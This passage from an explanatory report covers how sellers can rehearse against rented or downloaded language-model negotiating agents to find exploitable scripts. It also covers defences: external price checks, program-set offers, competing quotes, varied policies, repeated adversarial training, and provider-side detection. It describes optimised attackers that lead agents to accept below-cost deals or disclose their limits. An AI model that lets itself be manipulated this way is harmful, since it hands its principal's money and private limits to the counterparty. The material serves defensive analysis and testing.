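The same article cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will handle $1.44 billion of US online retail purchases from start to finish in 2026. At $60 each, that would be 24 million purchases. Even a model with a 4% share would account for nearly a million of them, more than a thousand times the 785 encounters needed to break even. But most of these agents probably choose among listed prices rather than haggle, so the gain per encounter could be very different.

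### One repair for everyone

A shared model also lets its provider fix a weakness for everyone with a single update. If ten companies used independent models, each with a 20% chance of a weakness, an average of two companies would have to find and fix their problems separately.

This doesn't automatically reduce buyers' losses. If every repair took a month, the average number of buyers vulnerable at any time would be the same in both markets. Sharing a model helps if it gets the problem fixed sooner, which it might, because the provider has more evidence. A buyer who pays $70 once can't tell that anything is wrong. A provider that could see the outcomes of 1,000 negotiations would probably notice that 25% were failing instead of 20%, since the standard error would be about 1.4 points. But providers may not know whether a conversation ended in a sale or what limit the buyer had set, and their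 privacy terms may stop them from looking.

The speed of repair also affects whether rehearsal pays. A seller with 100 buyers a day, 40% of them on the studied model, gains $260 a day and needs about 20 days to recover the $5,100 cost. If that seller expected the provider to repair weaknesses within two weeks, it wouldn't rehearse. The consultant's thousand sellers, with 100 buyers a day each, would together recover the cost in about half an hour.

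After a repair, sellers can rent the updated model as soon as buyers start using it, and search it for weaknesses again. The repair may also introduce a new weakness, as KataGo's patch against early passing did, and a shared update would deliver that weakness to every buyer at once. Buyers who run downloaded weights don't get the repair until they install a new version.

The provider could instead run the search before sellers do. Huang and colleagues make this case for strange tactics, since defenders can read the same Wikipedia articles that inspired theirs. In the million-buyer example, a search costing $5,100 could prevent up to $3.4 million in losses. But the provider doesn't bear those losses, and it earns fees from both the sellers' practice runs and the buyers' agents. It would lose money only if buyers left for another model, which they are unlikely to do over an $8.50 loss they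 can't see.

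## What protects a negotiating agent that anyone can rehearse against

A model's provider doesn't bear its customers' losses from bad deals, so buyers and sellers may have to protect their own agents. The simplest way is to take some decisions away from the model.

### Price limits outside the model

Many experiments put the limit price in the model's instructions. Bergemann and colleagues, for example, told their agents to recall their limits and calculate the gain before every decision. A counterparty may still persuade a model to ignore these instructions. Ordinary software can instead compare each offer's price with the limit before the model sends or accepts it, and nothing the counterparty writes can change the result.

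A check like this would have prevented the worst results in *Profit is the Red Team*, where optimised attackers got agents to accept less than their costs. But a new attacker could still push an agent to its limit. GPT-OSS-120B's average surplus in ultimatum bargaining fell from about 19.5 to −25 under attack. A price check guarantees only that the surplus doesn't fall below zero, which recovers 25 of the 44.5 points lost. For Kimi-K2, the guaranteed recovery is only 2.4 of 21.15 points. In the invented sale, an $80 limit doesn't stop the anchored script, which settles at $70.

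The check takes almost no computation, but it has to cover the whole contract. Software that checks only the item price would approve $75 for the item without counting the $20 delivery charge. For a wholesale order, the software would also have to estimate how much stock the buyer can resell.

### Letting a program set the offers

Software can also choose every offer and leave only the wording to the model. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, proposed this after finding that models playing buyers opened too high. GPT-4's first bid averaged 90% of its budget. In their method, OG-Narrator, a program calculates the offer on turn *t* of *T* from the budget *B*:

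*p* = (0.5 + 0.5*t*/*T*)*B*

If the seller asks for *p* or less, the program accepts. Otherwise it offers *p*, and the model writes a message to go with it.

Xia and colleagues tested seven models as buyers against a seller running GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models closed 14% to 62% of possible deals on their own and 76% to 90% with OG-Narrator. All seven went from an average loss to an average gain, including Phi-2, a small model that its developers hadn't trained for chat.

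Much of that gain came from the seller's weakness. With Yi-34B writing the messages, the buyer's average gain per completed deal was about twice the bargaining range, so the seller must often have sold below cost. Products with narrow ranges inflate this average, but a price check on the seller's side would still have blocked many deals.

The fixed schedule is also easy to exploit. With an $80 budget and ten turns, the buyer offers $40, $44, $48 and so on. A seller who has seen the program run can double the first offer to find the budget, then wait until the last turn.

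*FishBargain* (2025) divides the work in the same way for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. A planning component chooses the next move and the style of language, a program draws a price at random between two bounds, and a language model writes the message. The price depends on the buyer's latest offer and the lowest price the seller will accept.

The simulated opponents in *TERMS-Bench* also keep the choice of price separate from the wording of the message. The model that writes their messages is given a price to repeat exactly and is instructed not to add new information. Its template has no field for the opponent's limit price, so the model doesn't have that price to reveal. A deployed agent built this way would resist tactics like the one that won the MIT competition, which got agents to disclose the offers they might make.

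The drawback of following a price schedule is that the program can't recognise a good reason to depart from it. If a seller offers faster delivery for $3 more, the program needs a rule for valuing delivery, or the buyer will miss a trade that could help both sides.

### Competing quotes

A second seller can protect the buyer even when the first has a very effective script. Suppose that in the invented sale another seller offers the same item for $62 and keeps the offer open. The buyer's software lowers the limit from $80 to $62 and buys from the second seller if talks with the first fail. The table shows the buyer's average surplus:

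| First seller's approach | No second quote | Second quote of $62 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm $60 | $16.00 | $19.60 |
| Best rehearsed script | $7.50 | $18.00 |
| Buyer's loss from rehearsal | $8.50 | $1.60 |

In the last column, the buyer gains $20 in the 80% of talks that succeed at $60 and $18 in the rest. The rehearsed seller must charge less than $62, so its profit can't exceed $22.

Each additional quote saves less, on average, than the one before. If each quote is equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 and $80, independently of the others, the lowest of *n* quotes averages 50 + 30/(*n* + 1) dollars. One quote gives an average of $65, two give $60, three $57.50 and four $56. The buyer should stop when the time and fees for another quote would outweigh the likely saving.

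This calculation fails if the sellers' prices move together, for instance because they all bought the same script from one consultant. Competing quotes also don't help with a unique item, and they can mislead when one seller leaves out a fee that the others include. The software also has to wait for the quotes to arrive, and many shopping agents have instead accepted the first offer they received.

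Telling the model that it has alternatives may not be enough to protect it. In the house sale in *LLM Rationalis?*, changing the buyer's alternatives often left the price unchanged. The strong buyer was told only that a couple of other houses cost about the same, so it had no specific quote to use as a limit. An actual quote might have had more effect, especially if software enforced it.

Competition can also work against buyers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) studies one seller negotiating with several buyers, each of which sees only the messages the seller sends it. A buyer therefore can't check whether another buyer has really offered more.

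### Random offers and varied policies

Randomising an opening offer can make it harder to infer the buyer's budget, but basing the offer on public information works better. Suppose OG-Narrator opened randomly between 50% and 60% of the budget. A seller who received an opening offer of $44 could still tell that the budget was between about $73 and $88. An optional setting in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* instead picks each buyer's opening offer randomly between 25% and 30% of the public list price. The seller can predict this offer quite closely but learns nothing from it about the budget.

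As in the split of 100, random acceptance can make high prices unprofitable for the seller, though the buyer loses some deals. If the buyer's agent always accepts $60, a seller whose cost is $40 gains by asking for $70 only if the agent accepts that price more than two-thirds of the time.

But the agent doesn't know the seller's cost. A seller whose cost is $55 earns $5 at $60 and $15 at $70, so it will ask for $70 unless the agent accepts that price less than a third of the time. At that rate, the buyer would also lose more than two-thirds of its deals with sellers who truly can't go below $70, each worth $10 to the buyer.

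A company that supplies agents to many buyers could instead vary the agents' policies. In the invented sale, anchoring earns the seller $6.50 more than asking a firm $60 when the agent is ordinary, but $13 less when the agent disregards openings above $80. If the company told a random 40% of its agents to disregard such openings, a seller who couldn't tell the agents apart would lose an average of $1.30 per encounter by anchoring, so the other 60% would be protected too.

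The company might not want to give the instruction to every agent, because agents that follow it could lose deals with honest sellers who open high out of habit. But if only some agents get it, their buyers take on that risk while all buyers are protected, and they may object if they find out. A seller can also rehearse against a mixture of policies and look for a script that works on most of them, such as opening at $79.

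### Repeated training

Hardening an agent against known attacks isn't enough, as the retrained Go attackers showed. Wang and colleagues propose a repeated process in which developers improve the agent using the current attacker's episodes, optimise a new attacker against the improved agent, and measure the agent's exploitability again.

The negotiations for such a process are cheap. At 7 cents per negotiation, a prompt search that uses 600 of them costs about $42, so ten rounds would cost about $420. Training ten attackers by reinforcement learning, with 8,192 negotiations each, would cost about $5,700 in fees, plus computing. But counterparties pay the same prices, and they can start another search after the developer's last round.

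Developers can make better use of each round by installing the price check first. The hardening notes in *Profit is the Red Team* seem mostly to have taught agents to refuse deals worse than no deal, which the check can do reliably in software. Attackers would then have to look for ways to take more of the bargaining range, and the agent could learn to resist those.

Training against manipulative opponents might also make an agent refuse honest offers. Wang and colleagues' main results compare agents only against the optimised attacker, so they don't measure how many ordinary deals the hardened agents would lose. The analysis also excludes episodes in which an agent's output couldn't be turned into a valid action, so the published averages wouldn't reflect any increase in such malfunctions caused by hardening.

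### Simulating the opponent during the deal

An agent can also rehearse while it negotiates, using a second model that imitates the opponent based on the opponent's past behaviour. In the method that Liu and colleagues at Google Research published in February 2026, the agent devises several strategies before each turn and writes a message for each. It then simulates the rest of the talks for each message and sends the one that earned it the most in simulation.

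The researchers tested this in repeated sales where the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63. The opponent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and could see the full history. The table shows how much each model gained from simulating five candidates, compared with negotiating normally:

| Agent's model | Gain as buyer | Gain as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.02 ± 1.51 | 2.80 ± 2.06 |
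| Qwen3 | 10.04 ± 2.03 | 18.54 ± 2.46 |
| Llama-3.3 | 4.80 ± 1.68 | 14.74 ± 3.13 |

The paper doesn't give units for these gains, so they are better for comparing methods than for estimating profit. Simulation had the highest average gain in all six cases, and in six more where a Gemini agent faced Claude, Qwen or Llama opponents. Some leads were tiny. As a seller, Claude gained 2.80 with the full method and 2.78 with a version that skipped the separate strategies. Letting the models reason for longer was less reliable and lowered Claude's results as a seller.

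The advantage of rehearsing may come from choosing messages by simulated profit, since knowing the buyer's priorities didn't by itself help the sellers in the car sales run by Cosentino and colleagues.

Simulation with four candidates took a Gemini agent about 11 times as many tokens as usual. With ten, it took about 29 times as many, for nearly the same gain. If an ordinary negotiation costs 7 cents, using four candidates would raise the cost to about 80 cents. In the invented sale, that would be worthwhile if it recovered a tenth of the $8.50 that the buyer loses to the anchored script.

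The method's success depends on how well the second model predicts the opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that if its predicted probabilities are off by at most ε on each of the opponent's turns, the forecast profit, on a scale from 0 to 1, is off by at most ε times the number of those turns. The agent's choice can fall short of the best response by twice that amount, because the forecast can be too low for the best strategy and too high for the one the agent picks. The paper states a limit half that size. With five opponent turns and errors of 2% on each, the agent could lose up to 20% of the maximum profit, or $8 of the $40 in the invented sale.

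The second model can learn little from a rehearsed seller who meets each buyer only once. It is also instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent when the opponent's response is uncertain. This encourages the agent to try new approaches, but a seller could exploit it by being hard to predict. Modelling the opponent's average past behaviour is also risky, because a seller could be generous for many rounds and then raise its prices, as in the scheme against mean-based buyers.

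Simulation kept its advantage against three kinds of opponent that learned from earlier rounds, but nobody had optimised those opponents against it. A seller who rented the whole set-up could optimise an opponent against it, though each practice run would cost 11 times as much. In the earlier example, practice fees would rise from $100 to about $1,100. Including $5,000 for the specialist's time, the seller would break even after about 940 encounters instead of 785.

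### What model providers can do

Providers could forbid rehearsal, look for it in their records, or test their models against it before release. The restrictions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms don't mention practice negotiations. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from reverse engineering the service, using its output to develop competing AI models, extracting data in ways the service doesn't permit, and getting around usage limits. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, in effect since June 2025, also bar customers from reverse engineering or duplicating the service, and from using it to build a competing product or train competing models.

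A seller who gives a rented model a buyer's instructions and bargains with it is using the service in an ordinary way. The clauses on competing models could matter more if the seller trains its own negotiator against the rented model, but a specialised bargaining model may not count as a competitor. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also require customers to follow its separate usage policies, which could still apply.

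The consumer terms are stricter in some respects. OpenAI forbids users to extract output automatically, which would rule out running hundreds of scripted negotiations through a personal ChatGPT account. Anthropic forbids consumers to use its services "to deceive any person". That could cover a false claim made to a buyer's agent, because a person bears the loss, but it wouldn't cover an anchoring offer that contains no false claim.

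Even with a clear ban on rehearsal, a provider would struggle to tell it from product testing. A company testing its own purchasing agent runs a fixed prompt through hundreds of negotiations against simulated sellers and compares the profits. A seller rehearsing against that company's agent does the same. The conversations may look identical, because the two uses differ in whose agent the prompt represents and what the user plans to do with the results.

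Suppose 10,000 accounts run negotiations in bulk, and 100 of them are rehearsing against other people's agents. A detector that catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 575 accounts, of which only 80 (14%) are rehearsing. Blocking all 575 would mostly affect companies that are testing their own agents, including for the weaknesses that sellers look for.

A provider might get better evidence by checking whether tactics from one customer's practice runs later appear in live negotiations with other customers' agents, but its privacy commitments would limit how it could use what it found. An edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* that still refers to ChatGPT Team allows OpenAI to use customers' content to enforce its policies, but not to improve its services. Under those terms, OpenAI could investigate a suspicious account but couldn't train a more resistant model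 on its conversations.

Testing before release avoids these problems, because the provider can generate its own negotiations. It could run a profit-driven search on each new model and publish how much the attacker gained. No provider seems to do this yet. The result would apply to the model with the provider's test instructions, so customers would still have to test their finished agents with their own instructions and software.

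None of these measures works against someone who practises on downloaded weights, because the developer can't see the runs or withdraw the model. Restricting access to closed models may not protect them either, because the buyer that was trained against a downloadable Qwen model also did well against GPT-5.4, which was not used in its training.

### How to test a protection

A test that replays old attacks can make a useless protection look effective. Suppose the invented buyer tries two protections, one that ignores openings above $80 and one that never pays more than $60. A new search for attacks on the first protection finds a script that opens at $79 and settles at $68, which the agent accepts 78% of the time. The last column assumes that a fifth of ordinary sellers have a cost of $65.

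| Buyer's agent | Old script earns | Best new script earns | Deals closed with ordinary sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | $22.50 | $22.50 | 80% |
| Disregards openings above $80 | $3.00 | $21.84 | 80% |
| Never pays more than $60 | $0.00 | $16.00 | 64% |

In the new search, the first protection saves the buyer almost nothing, though both protections seem to work against the old script. The second brings the seller back to what it earned with a firm $60, but the $60 cap also makes the buyer lose a fifth of its ordinary deals.

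Whether the cap benefits the buyer overall depends on how many sellers rehearse. It raises the buyer's surplus against a rehearsed seller from $7.50 to $16. If sellers with a cost of $65 would otherwise have sold at $72 in 80% of negotiations, the cap lowers the buyer's average surplus with ordinary sellers from $14.08 to $12.80. In this example, the cap raises the buyer's average surplus across all sellers only if more than about 13% of them have rehearsed.

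For a credible test, testers first install the protection and freeze the agent, including any software around the model. They then optimise a new attacker against this complete system, giving it at least as many practice runs as the attacker that beat the unprotected agent. They should start some searches from old attackers and others from scratch, in case the protection has opened a new weakness. Finally, they measure the winning attacker's profit in new negotiations, counting failed deals and malfunctions as zero, and run the agent against ordinary counterparties to count the deals it loses.

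The final comparison needs enough runs to detect a useful difference. Wang and colleagues used 20 runs per agent. If profits vary as much as they do under the anchored script, 20 runs could reliably detect only a difference of about $8 or more, and detecting a $2 difference would take about 340 runs per agent. The testers should also publish how many practice runs the attacker had, because a counterparty with more practice runs may find a tactic the testers missed.
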